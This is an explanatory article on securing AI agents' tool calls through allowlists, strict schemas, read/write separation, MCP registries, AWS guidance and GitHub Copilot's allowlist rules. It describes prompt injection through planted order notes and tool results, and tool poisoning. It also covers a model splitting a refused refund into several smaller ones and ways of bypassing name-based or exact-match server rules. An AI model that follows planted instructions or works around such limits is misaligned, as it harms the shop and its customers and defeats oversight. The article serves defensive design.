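# Tool allowlists, strict argument schemas and the separation of read and write tools in AI agents

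## How an agent calls a tool, and where a call can be limited

An AI agent is a language model that an application, called the host, runs in a loop. The model only produces text, so it needs tools to look up an order, send an email or delete a file. Tools are functions that the host can execute, and each has a name, a description and a specification of its arguments. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run that tool with particular values. The host carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. The host also holds the connections and credentials the tools need.

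Many hosts find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called MCP servers offer tools to the hosts that connect to them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

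People who deploy agents have three ways to limit these calls. They can restrict which tools the agent has, ideally to a vetted list. They can define each tool's arguments so strictly that few harmful values are valid. And they can treat a tool that changes something as a privileged operation, which needs more authority than an ordinary call, such as a separate credential or a person's approval.

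### One call from start to finish

An online shop's support agent might have three tools: `find_order` looks up an order by its number, `issue_refund` returns money to the card the customer paid with, and `send_email` sends a message. The first is a read tool, meant to return information and change nothing. The other two are write tools, which change the state of the world. Sending an email counts as a change, just as a refund does, because the email can't be unsent.

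A customer writes that the mug in order 481516 arrived broken and that she would like her $18 back. The host assembles the model's input from the shop's standing instructions, her message and the definitions of the three tools. If the tools sit on an MCP server, the host has fetched those definitions with a request named `tools/list`. The definition of the refund tool might look like this:

```json
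{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of one order to the original card.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10000 },
      "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "late", "not_received"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
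    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The block under `inputSchema` is the argument schema, written in JSON Schema, a common notation for stating which data is valid. The order number must have six digits, the amount must be a whole number of cents up to $100, and the reason must be one of three words. The last setting rules out any argument that the schema does not list.

The model responds with a call to `find_order` for order 481516. It has no direct connection to the shop's database. In the message diagram of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the model's call goes to the host (strictly, to a component of the host called the client), the host sends a `tools/call` request to the server, and the result returns to the model by the same route. The request is small. The sample that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July 2026 version contains the tool's name,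 an object with the arguments, and a little data about the sender and the protocol version. The sample also includes the tool's name in a header, so a proxy between the host and server can identify the tool without parsing the body.

The lookup shows that one mug, priced at $18.00, was delivered on Tuesday. The host adds this to the model's input, and the model proposes `issue_refund` with 1800 cents and the reason "damaged". The host runs that call, then a third that sends a confirmation email, and the model writes its reply. The host could have refused any of the three calls before running it.

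A model may try again after a call is refused. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes faults in the structure of a request from errors in carrying it out, such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range. It recommends that hosts pass the second kind back to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. This is useful when the model has made a formatting mistake, but it can also help the model get around a limit. If a model proposes a $250 refund and learns that the maximum is $100, it may then propose three smaller refunds, all of them valid. Surapani and colleagues count "aggregation bounds", roughly limits on the total effect of a series of permitted calls, among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

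### Where each limit acts

The host limits which tools are available before the model reads the customer's message. If the host leaves `issue_refund` out of the definitions, the model has no refund tool to choose. An MCP server can also narrow the list, since the specification lets it return only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. The host still has to check the name in each call against its list, because a model can name a tool it wasn't offered, either by mistake or because the name appeared in something it read.

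That list can be an allowlist, which permits only what is on it, or a denylist, which blocks only what is on it. The argument for allowlists dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, on a page that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a computer security course. One of the principles, fail-safe defaults, is to "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They reasoned that if someone forgets an entry on an allowlist, the system refuses a legitimate request and a user soon complains, whereas a forgotten entry on a denylist lets through a request that should have been refused, which normal use may never reveal. If the supplier of the shop's order tools adds `delete_order` in an update, a denylist written before the update won't include it, so the agent will be able to call it.

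Massacci later pointed out that the principle works only if denying access leaves the system in a safe state. It usually does, but if the host allows the refund and then blocks the confirmation email, the job is left half-finished and the customer writes in again. Blocking an agent partway through a longer sequence of changes could cause worse problems.

The argument schema applies once the model has proposed a call. MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and a host that has the schema can run the same check before sending the call. However, a schema cannot catch many errors. If the model transposes two digits and proposes $81 for the $18 mug, the value passes because it is a whole number of cents under the maximum. A valid order number that belongs to someone else also passes. Catching these errors requires code that can read the order itself, normally inside the tool.

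A tool call also needs a meaning that one can write a rule about. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that clicks and keystrokes in a browser lack such a meaning, since a rule about clicks can't distinguish a click that pays an invoice from one that doesn't. A support agent that used a mouse on the shop's admin pages, for example, would have no `amount_cents` argument to cap.

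A well-formed call to a tool on the list may still need extra authority before it runs. The shop might let the agent issue refunds under $50 and require a supervisor to approve anything above. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege, and their examples were a bank deposit box with two keys and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the right command. If the two keys are kept apart, no single accident or deception is enough to open the box. MCP largely leaves extra authority to the host. Its specification recommends, with "SHOULD" rather than the binding "MUST", that a human be able to deny a call and that sensitive operations prompt for confirmation.

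Deciding which calls need this treatment requires separating reads from writes, and the web has had a convention for this for decades. Every request in HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers, begins with a method such as GET, which fetches a page, or POST, which submits something. The HTTP/1.0 standard, in a passage available as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, records the convention that GET and HEAD (a GET that returns only the headers) should only retrieve data. Those methods are called "safe", and browsers can present the others in a special way so that the user notices when an action may be unsafe. The convention matters even more to software that runs unattended. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* explains that it defines which requests a search engine's crawler or a small script can reasonably make without causing damage.

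The label covers what the client asks for. A server may well write to its logs on a GET, MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes, and the method still counts as safe because the client did not request the change. Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the current standard, makes a related point about PUT, a method that replaces stored data: the intent is visible to everyone along the route, while only the server knows the exact effect. A tool called `find_order` is in the same situation. Its name and description state an intention, and the shop has to take the effect on trust or test it. (MCP has a field for such labels, and requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.)

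HTTP also shows the problem with mixing reads and writes. A complicated search often does not fit into the address of a GET request, so developers have long sent searches by POST, which forces every program along the way to assume that the search changes something. In June 2026 the standards body for the internet addressed this by adding QUERY, a safe method that can carry a request body (InfoQ, 2026). A shop that bundled lookups and refunds into one `manage_order` tool would recreate the problem, because it would have to either make a supervisor approve every lookup or let refunds through without approval.

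### A check in code and an instruction in the prompt

The shop could instead write "never refund more than $100" in the standing instructions, and this would work most of the time. But the model's output depends on its whole input, which includes the customer's message and any tool results as well as the instruction, so the wording of a message can affect whether the model follows the rule. The schema's maximum is enforced by a program that compares the refund amount with 10000 and never reads the customer's message, so it rejects a refund of 25000 however the customer phrases her request.

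Christodorescu and colleagues describe this in terms of the trusted computing base, which in computer security is the part of a system that everything else relies on to enforce the rules. This part is deterministic in older systems, but an agent that polices itself uses a language model for it. They see three problems with this. First, a model that refuses unauthorized requests 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Second, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, whereas engineers can sometimes prove this for conventional code. Third, attackers can use search and optimization to find inputs that look harmless but still produce a violation.

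The 99% figure overstates the protection, because an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt failed independently with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than this.

The instruction is still useful, because a rule in code can compare an amount with a maximum but cannot judge whether a photograph shows a broken mug. The shop needs the model to make such judgments correctly most of the time. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that combines learned judgment with fixed rules. One component learns what information a task requires, and a rule-based filter enforces the schema even when the learned component is wrong.

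The code also has to run on every call. Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised being sceptical of any scheme that saves effort by reusing the result of an earlier check. A button that approves a tool for all later calls is such a scheme, because the supervisor who clicks it on an $18 refund also approves later refunds she has not seen.

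### Three sources of harm

The most obvious source of bad calls is the model's own error. Zhang and colleagues list misread requests among the main difficulties in securing agents, because people phrase requests ambiguously and an agent acts on its interpretation. The support agent may refund the wrong one of two orders, or the whole order when the customer meant one item. Strict argument schemas help most here, since many mistakes produce odd values, and an approval step catches some of the rest. The tool allowlist prevents the worst mistakes, since an agent with no `delete_order` tool can't delete an order by accident.

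Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it came from its user. The attacker may be a customer who writes instructions into an order's delivery note, which `find_order` then returns with the rest of the order. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent whose flight search returns a planted note that leads it to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker. Filtering out such text is hard because agents have to follow some of what they read, such as a tool's documentation, which is meant to change the model's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore distinguish a harmful injection from a legitimate change of plan by where the text came from and how much it changes the plan. They add that the origin is hard to establish in current systems.

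The underlying pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which it was using for each file.

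The support agent is a deputy of this kind. It holds the shop's authority over all orders and takes its order numbers from whoever writes in. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the person it works for. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it, so that users can pass on only the access they have. The shop comes closest to this by running `find_order` with the logged-in customer's rights, so that entering a stranger's order number gives no access to the order. The Model Context Protocol guidance says that an identifier issued by a server, such as one for a shopping basket, "is a name, not a capability", and advises servers with authenticated callers to check the caller's rights to it on every call.

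A schema protects less against injection than against error, because an attacker's call can be well formed. It helps when it allows no harmful values. If `send_email` takes an order number and the server looks up the address, planted text cannot redirect the message to an outsider. An injection can also only make the agent call tools on its list. If a harmful call uses a listed tool and fits the schema, only approval can still stop it, and that depends on how carefully the approver checks the call.

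The supplier that runs the server behind `send_email` receives every message the agent sends, so a dishonest supplier, or an intruder who controls its systems, can copy them all. This can happen even when the arguments are valid and the supervisor approved the call, because the schema and the approval don't control what the tool does with the message afterwards. A check on the supplier's own server doesn't help if the supplier is dishonest or compromised. The allowlist can help if its entries record who makes each tool and which version somebody examined. MCP allows a server's set of tools to change over time, so approving a supplier by name gives little assurance about next month's tools. Developers usually handle the same problem with ordinary software packages by pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version. Limiting credentials also helps, since a supplier whose tool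 never receives the refund credential cannot misuse it.

A tool's supplier can also inject instructions. In the travel example, the planted note comes from a compromised search tool, so one bad tool on the allowlist can lead the agent to use its other, uncompromised tools against the user. The argument limits and approvals on those other tools still apply.

### Least privilege when the task is not yet known

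All three limits apply the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Applying it requires somebody to know what the job is. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app is built for a fixed set of tasks, its developer selects permissions from a menu, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent's task comes from a request in ordinary language, which arrives at run time and may soon change. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site. If the user then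 asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write.

The shop's agent needs only `find_order` to tell a customer where her parcel is, but it needs all three tools to help the customer with the broken mug. The shop does not know in advance which kind of request will come in, so it gives the agent all three tools for every conversation. The agent can therefore pay out money even when a customer only asks about a parcel.

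The host could choose the allowed tools afresh for each request, but if a language model makes that choice, it has the same weakness as the instruction in the prompt. Before the agent has read anything from outside, the host can base this policy on the user's words alone. By the second request, the context may contain planted text that could influence the new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the context and deriving the policy again, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned, and they leave the general problem open. Zhang and colleagues, on the other hand, argue that fixed, hand-written access rules quickly become inadequate when plans change as the agent works.

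Both points seem right, and together they favour setting some limits in advance and leaving other decisions until the agent calls a tool. The shop can use the tool list and the schemas to rule out actions that no conversation should need, such as deleting orders or refunding more than $100. A person, or a rule that checks the order, can settle what depends on the conversation, such as whether this customer should get this refund. The fixed limits will be looser than least privilege strictly requires, because they have to allow every legitimate request the shop expects.

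## What a registry of approved tools records: the official MCP Registry and AWS's guidance

An organisation that sets an agent's tool list in advance can use a registry to record which tools it allows and why. This kind of registry, an approved registry, contains only tools that the organisation has examined and is willing to run. A public registry is a catalogue in which anyone may list a tool, so an organisation that treats one as its approved list will let its agent use code that nobody has checked.

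### The official MCP Registry: a verified name and a pointer

The official MCP Registry is the central catalogue of publicly available MCP servers. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP. It is still in preview, so its format may change. The registry stores descriptions of servers but not their code, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The code stays in a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, or runs on the supplier's own machines.

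Each entry is a file named `server.json`. If the supplier of the shop's order tools published one, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "com.example/orders",
  "description": "Look up and manage shop orders",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "packages": [{
    "registryType": "npm",
    "identifier": "@example/orders-mcp",
    "version": "2.3.1",
    "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
  }]
}
```

The `packages` block specifies where a host can get the server's code and how to communicate with the server (`stdio` means the host runs the server on its own machine). An entry for a remote server has a web address instead. Neither kind of entry has a standard field for the server's tools, so a host gets the list of tools only when it connects to the server and requests it.

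The start of the name shows who published the entry. A publisher who logs in through GitHub gets names that begin with `io.github.` and the account name. The registry lets only an owner of a GitHub organisation publish under the organisation's name, so an ordinary member can't overwrite its servers. A company can use its web domain instead. It creates a pair of cryptographic keys, posts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs its login with the private key. The registry tries every valid key it finds in the DNS records, so a company that replaces a leaked key must also delete the old record. Otherwise, anyone who has the leaked key can still publish under the company's name.

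The registry requires a package to name the server that lists it, so that a publisher with a verified name can't point an entry at a stranger's package. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, an npm package names the server in a field called `mcpName`, and a PyPI package does so in its readme file. Only someone who controls the package can add this name. The publishing rules in Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official text, also limit packages to a short list of public package registries and exclude private registries and mirrors.

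Publishers can't edit a published version. The official MCP Registry requires a new version string for each publication and rejects strings that look like ranges, such as "1.2 or later". The registry also marks one version as "latest", but approving "latest" is a poor choice because the label can move to another version. It normally goes to the highest version number, but a new version whose string doesn't follow the usual numbering gets the label regardless of what came before. For a remote server, the version is just a label beside an address, and the supplier can change the code behind that address without publishing anything.

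These checks establish who published an entry, but not whether the server is safe. The registry's maintainers leave security scanning to the package registries and to other catalogues that copy the entries. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says the registry will remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but will keep servers with security vulnerabilities. It advises readers to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Antanavicius, one of the maintainers, told Socket that they had also postponed countermeasures against tool poisoning, where someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description.

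The project therefore expects hosts to use a subregistry, a catalogue that copies the official registry's entries and adds its own information, and advises them not to read the official registry directly. The sample in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* adds a user rating, a download count and the date and result of a security scan. A company can run its own subregistry to control which servers its AI tools can use and to add internal servers that the public registry doesn't accept, according to Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*.

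### AWS's guidance: a list that agents cannot bypass

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises organisations to keep one central registry of approved tools under version control, block any tool that isn't in it, check continually that deployed agents comply, and cut off deprecated tools automatically (*AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*).

The most basic failure AWS warns against is letting agents find and call any tool without a review. A less obvious one is keeping the registry as a static document. If the shop lists its approved tools in a spreadsheet, the list can't stop the agent from calling an unlisted tool that a developer has connected. AWS also warns against assessing remote servers as if they were local, since a remote server sends data outside the organisation. It also warns against leaving approved tools without fixed versions, because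 agents then pick up unreviewed code.

In AWS's design, agents reach their tools only through a gateway. By default, any agent that can reach the gateway can call every tool an administrator has added to it, so adding `issue_refund` for the support agent would also make it available to an agent that writes product descriptions. AWS therefore adds access policies that refuse any call no rule permits. A separate process compares the registry with the actual configuration and raises an alert when they differ, for example because somebody connected a tool without registering it.

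Developers also start MCP servers on their own computers, where the gateway can't control them. For these servers, AWS suggests a file of approved servers that the developers' software downloads at startup and about once a day. GitHub Copilot can use a list of the same general kind. Kiro's *MCP* documents how this works in Kiro, AWS's coding tool. If a server disappears from the list, Kiro shuts it down and won't let the user add it back. If the installed version differs from the listed one, Kiro restarts the server at the listed version. Kiro turns MCP off entirely when it can't reach the service that holds the settings. These checks run on the developer's machine, and someone with administrative access to it can get around them, according to Kiro's documentation. The file is still useful for preventing accidents and casual rule-breaking, but stopping a determined user requires a control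 outside the machine.

AWS also offers a ready-made catalogue, Agent Registry, which AWS (2026) released in preview in April. A publisher drafts and submits a record, and a curator approves or rejects it. InfoQ (2026) reported that a record becomes discoverable only after approval. This controls what people and agents find when they search. It doesn't by itself stop an agent from calling a server whose address it already has, so a company would still need the gateway and the policies.

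Government agencies give much the same advice as AWS, whose guidance might look like a sales pitch because nearly every step uses an AWS product. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It recommends trusted registries and lists of approved tools, according to TechInformed. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the rule as a ban on components not on the organisation's approved list.

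### What each field is for

AWS suggests storing a tool's name, approved version, required permissions, data classification, and review and expiry dates. Anyone deciding whether an agent may use the tool will need a few more fields.

The host uses the identity field to match a call to a record, so the field has to contain the server's name as well as the tool's. Two suppliers could both offer a tool named `issue_refund`, and a host that compared only tool names would accept either.

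The host can use the version to check whether the code it is about to run is the code the reviewer examined. This matters because a supplier can make an approved tool malicious in an update, as the publisher of the email server postmark-mcp did. For a remote server, the record can hold a hash of the tool's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the description or schema changes. The hash stays the same if only the server's code changes.

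The owner field names the person inside the organisation who is responsible for the tool and should be contacted when something goes wrong with it. AWS's suggested entries don't include an owner. AWS Agent Registry does record who published each entry, but the publisher may be a developer who has since moved to another team. A bought-in tool also needs an owner who can switch it off, so naming the supplier is not enough.

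The source field records where the code comes from, which determines how deep the review goes. A reviewer can read the code of a public package, but for a remote server has to ask what the supplier does with the data and may also want to restrict the network connection.

A server may offer more tools than the agent needs, so the record should list the permitted ones. Otherwise, when the shop approves a server for `find_order`, the agent also gets `delete_order`. Some registries built on the official format already add such a list. For example, Stacklok, which makes software for running MCP servers, has a registry entry that lists three tools for looking up software vulnerabilities and puts the server in a "Community" tier.

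The shop uses the data field to decide which agents may have the tool and with what credentials. An agent that drafts advertisements should not have a tool that returns home addresses, even if the tool only reads. The effect field records whether the tool changes anything and whether anybody can undo the change, and the shop uses it to decide which calls need approval. The reviewer should fill in this field by testing the tool, not by relying on its description.

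The review and expiry dates set when an approval lapses, and the withdrawal field specifies what happens if the company stops trusting a tool sooner. The official registry distinguishes "deprecated" from "deleted", and a company could reasonably let a deprecated tool run while its users move to a replacement, but stop a deleted one at once. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that publishers can't delete their servers. That appears to be out of date, since the copy of the registry's code on GitCode includes a February 2026 change that lets publishers mark versions as deprecated or deleted and add a message for users. A deleted entry stays readable in the official registry, so a subregistry that copies entries but ignores their status may keep offering malware. Keeping the entry is still sensible, because investigators will want to know after an incident which version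 the agents were running at the time.

### Rating the risk

A risk rating summarizes the rest of a tool's record as a level, which determines the conditions of use. Official bodies don't seem to have published a scale that ranks individual agent tools. The closest is a taxonomy in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a report by NIST, the US standards agency, on a workshop with about 140 experts. The experts proposed seven ways to classify tools, including what the tool does, how severe and reversible the possible harms are, and how easily people can observe its effects.

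NIST worked out two of these schemes, and one of them suits a registry well. It sorts tools into six categories by permission (read only, constrained write or write) and environment (trusted or untrusted). For example, a coding agent in a trusted repository has write permission in a trusted environment, while an agent that operates a whole computer has write permission in an untrusted one. The `issue_refund` tool has constrained write permission because its schema caps the amount, and its environment is untrusted because customers write the messages.

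NIST doesn't rank the cells of its grid. The extremes are easy to rank, but it is hard to say whether a read tool exposed to the open internet is riskier than a constrained write tool in a trusted setting, because that depends on the data and on the agent's other tools. NIST notes that a risk-based taxonomy depends on deployment conditions, and it offers the grid as a starting point for an organisation's own assessment.

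Other published schemes mostly rate something broader than a tool. The scoring system from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, covers ten categories of agent risk, the first of which is tool misuse. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rates AI technologies with a system called RiskRubric, and *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced a revision for agents in June. The online guide Agentic Threat Modeling rates threats with a matrix of severity and likelihood. The shop can apply this matrix to its tools by asking what the worst realistic misuse of each one would be.

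For `find_order`, that would be showing one customer's order to another. Suppose the shop rates this as medium severity. If the tool runs with the shop's full access, an attacker only has to type someone else's order number. The guide calls a threat "likely" when a single missing control is enough, and a likely threat of medium severity is a high risk. If the tool runs with the logged-in customer's rights, the attacker has to take over an account or find another flaw first. The threat is then only "possible", and the risk drops to medium. For `issue_refund`, the obvious misuse is a false claim that a mug arrived broken. Anyone can make such a claim, so the threat is at least likely, and with medium severity the risk is high.

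### Two illustrative records

| Field | `find_order` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Server and version | `com.example/orders`, 2.3.1 | `com.example.pay/refunds`, 4.0, with a hash of the definition |
| Owner | Head of customer support | Finance manager |
| Source | Public npm package, run by the shop | Remote server, run by the payment company |
| Permitted tools | `find_order` only | `issue_refund` only |
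| Data reached | Names, addresses, order contents | Order numbers, amounts |
| Effect | Reads | Pays out money; hard to reverse |
| Rating | Medium | High |
| Conditions of use | Customer's own rights; no approval; delivery notes left out | Separate credential; supervisor approves $50 and above; one refund per order; daily limit of $500 |
| Reviewed and expires | 1 October 2026; 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2026; 1 January 2027 |
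| Withdrawal | Staff look up orders by hand | Shop revokes the credential; staff issue refunds |

The medium rating lets the agent look up orders as often as it needs without human approval, as long as the customer's rights limit what it sees. The high rating requires a separate credential, more frequent reviews and a supervisor's approval for larger sums. The limits per order and per day keep the agent from splitting a large refund into several small ones. The host or the payment company has to count the refunds, because an argument schema checks each call separately.

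One condition on `find_order` is that its result leaves out the delivery note. The agent loses little without the note, which can carry a prompt injection into a conversation where the agent can also call `issue_refund`. Rating each tool separately misses this risk, so the reviewer has to look at the agent's whole set of tools.

### Delay, workarounds and stale ratings

A registry that pins versions needs a review for every update, which takes time. In the preview of AWS Agent Registry, any update returned a record to draft, according to daily.dev, so even correcting a typo in a description required a second approval. Reviewing such edits makes some sense, because the model reads descriptions and a changed one can change its behaviour. The delay does more harm when the update fixes a security flaw, because pinning keeps every agent on the flawed version until somebody approves the fix. AWS's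 documentation shows that an administrator can enable automatic approval, but this removes the review as well as the delay. A fast queue for security fixes, with a person still reviewing each one, seems better.

People who find the queue too slow may bypass it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reported that security experts had found agents running at many organisations without the knowledge of IT and security teams. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by TechInformed, 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems, and 65% had had an incident involving agents in the previous 12 months. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the results. An organisation that can't list its agents is unlikely to have a full list of their tools, but these figures don't show how many organisations keep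 an approved registry. Nor can that be estimated from the two early adopters of AWS's product that daily.dev names, Southwest Airlines and Zuora.

A rating can also become outdated when the tool itself hasn't changed. The shop rated `find_order` as medium because it runs with the customer's rights. If a developer later switches it to an account with full access, perhaps so that it also works for telephone orders, the same matrix would give a high risk, but the record would still show medium and the expiry date would not force a review until April. A change of credentials should therefore trigger its own review. AWS's comparison of registry and configuration could detect the change if the record lists the permissions the tool needs. A tool that expires over a holiday weekend stops working when nobody is there to renew it, so the owner needs a warning some weeks before.

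Withdrawing a server can also be slow. Subregistries are expected to check the official registry for changes about once an hour, and Kiro downloads its list at startup and every 24 hours. If a company copied its list automatically from such a subregistry, a server marked as deleted in the official registry could keep running on a developer's machine for about 25 hours, or longer if a person had to edit the list. In an emergency, the shop would do better to revoke the tool's credential or block the tool at the gateway, then correct the registry.

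## GitHub Copilot's allowlist: how a host recognises an approved server

To enforce an allowlist, a host has to decide whether the program it is starting, or the web address it is connecting to, is the approved server described in a registry record. This is difficult. In GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that can work as an agent, users could easily get around GitHub's first method of matching servers to a list, and GitHub released a second within a year.

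Copilot runs in several programs, which GitHub calls clients. They include code editors such as Microsoft's VS Code, a command-line program called Copilot CLI, and a desktop app. Copilot also runs in the cloud.

### From a registry to a settings file

In September 2025, GitHub let companies test a policy for MCP servers. An administrator enters the address of the company's own registry and picks one of two options. Under "Allow all", the registry is a set of recommendations. Under "Registry only", Copilot runs only the servers that the registry lists. At first only Insiders, the early-access edition of VS Code, enforced the policy, according to GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders*. The stable edition displayed the registry but let every server run. Copilot recognised local servers, which run on the developer's own machine, by their ID alone. GitHub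 promised to check their commands, arguments and environment variables from October.

Enforcement reached the stable edition of VS Code in November, but without the stricter check on local servers. According to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, Copilot checked a remote server's name and URL against the registry, but only the name of a local server. GitHub advised companies with strict security requirements to list only remote servers. Following that advice would rule out the shop's order-lookup package, which runs locally.

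The registry policy is still in preview, and GitHub isn't prioritising its development, according to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*. GitHub now recommends two settings instead, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`, which became generally available in August 2026. A company's administrators write them in a managed settings file, and Copilot applies them on each developer's machine.

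### Why a name is not enough

A developer connects a server by adding an entry to a configuration file. The entry has a label and either a web address or a command. For the shop's order tools, the label might be `com.example/orders` and the command `npx -y @example/orders-mcp@2.3.1`, where `npx` downloads and runs an npm package.

The label is only text in a file that the developer can edit. If a host checks only the label against the registry, it will run whatever the command starts, as long as the label matches. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* states that the policy matches only names or IDs and that users can bypass it by editing configuration files. GitHub makes no exception there for remote servers, despite what it said in November about checking their URLs, so a company shouldn't rely on that check.

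The official MCP Registry's checks on publishers don't solve this, because they don't cover the labels in a developer's own files. A developer might also create a mismatch without meaning any harm, by fixing a bug in her own copy of the order server and leaving the old label in place. The shop would then be running code that its reviewer never saw.

### What each matcher establishes

Each rule in the managed settings identifies a server by its name, its URL or its command. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* gives the details.

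A `serverName` rule compares the label, so it has the same weakness as the registry policy. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* describes the rule as a convenience and "not a security control". It is the only choice for servers that run inside the client's memory, because they have no command or URL to compare.

A `serverUrl` rule compares a remote server's address with a pattern, where an asterisk can stand for any subdomain or any path. A match shows where Copilot connects, but not what code runs there. A wildcard also allows servers that don't exist yet, which is reasonable on a domain where the company controls what goes online, but risky on a hosting service shared with strangers.

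People can write the same address in several ways, so Copilot converts the pattern and the address to a standard form before comparing them. For example, it puts the host name in lower case and removes the default port number. It also stops a wildcard in the host name from matching text in the path. Otherwise, an address on a stranger's domain might pass because its path contained the company's domain.

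A `serverCommand` rule matches a local server only if its command and every argument are the same as in the rule and in the same order. Wildcards are not supported. How tightly the rule controls which code runs depends on the command. GitHub's sample configuration permits `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`, which starts a server for controlling a web browser, but the code that `latest` refers to may change while the command stays the same. A rule that ends in `@2.3.1` fixes the version, so Copilot will refuse version 2.4.0 until an administrator edits the rule. A rule for `node server.js` will still match if the contents of that file change.

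A command also runs with environment variables, named values that a program reads when it starts, and some of them change which code the program loads. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings with the same names as Copilot's, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code's command rules don't compare these variables. GitHub mentions only the command and its arguments in describing Copilot's rules, so a company should probably assume that Copilot doesn't compare the variables either.

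Amp, another coding agent, interprets the command instead of comparing it word for word. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, it looks up the package name from the command in the company's registry. It refuses options that would fetch the package from somewhere else, as well as a list of environment variables that change what runs. Developers can therefore start an approved package in slightly different ways, but the approval covers every version of it. Amp also checks launch options against a denylist, so a dangerous option gets through if Amp's developers have overlooked it.

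Exact matching works well in an allowlist, because any difference blocks the server, but in a denylist any difference lets the server through. For example, GitHub's sample configuration denies a command that gives a file server access to the whole disk, but adding one option to that command stops the rule from matching. A company that wants to block the server reliably therefore needs an allowlist that leaves it out.

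### Three servers and two rules

Suppose the shop's developers use Copilot, and the shop runs its internal MCP servers at `mcp.shop.example`. It wants to permit all of them except the payroll server:

```json
{
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.shop.example/*" }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.shop.example/payroll" }
  ]
}
```

A developer adds a stock server at `https://mcp.shop.example/stock`. The server doesn't match the deny rule and does match the allow rule, so Copilot runs it regardless of the label she gives it.

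She then adds the payroll server. Its address matches both rules, and Copilot blocks it because a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. But the deny rule has no wildcard, so it covers only that address. If the shop later put a second payroll server at `/payroll-archive`, Copilot would run it.

Finally, she adds the supplier's order package, which runs on her machine with `npx`. URL rules don't apply to local servers, so neither rule matches and Copilot blocks the package. The shop could permit it by adding a `serverCommand` rule with the exact command and version.

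A `serverName` rule for `com.example/orders` would also work, but it would admit any local server with that label. Adding a command rule prevents this. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that once an allowlist contains a command rule, every local server has to match a command rule, and a matching name no longer admits it. URL rules have the same effect on remote servers.

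### Which rules win, and in which client

A company can deliver managed settings from a repository on GitHub, through the software that manages its computers, or as a file on each machine. If several sources contain lists, a server must be on every allowlist and is blocked by a match on any denylist, so adding a source can only tighten the rules. With no allowlist, Copilot permits every server that no deny rule blocks, while an empty allowlist blocks everything except Copilot's built-in servers.

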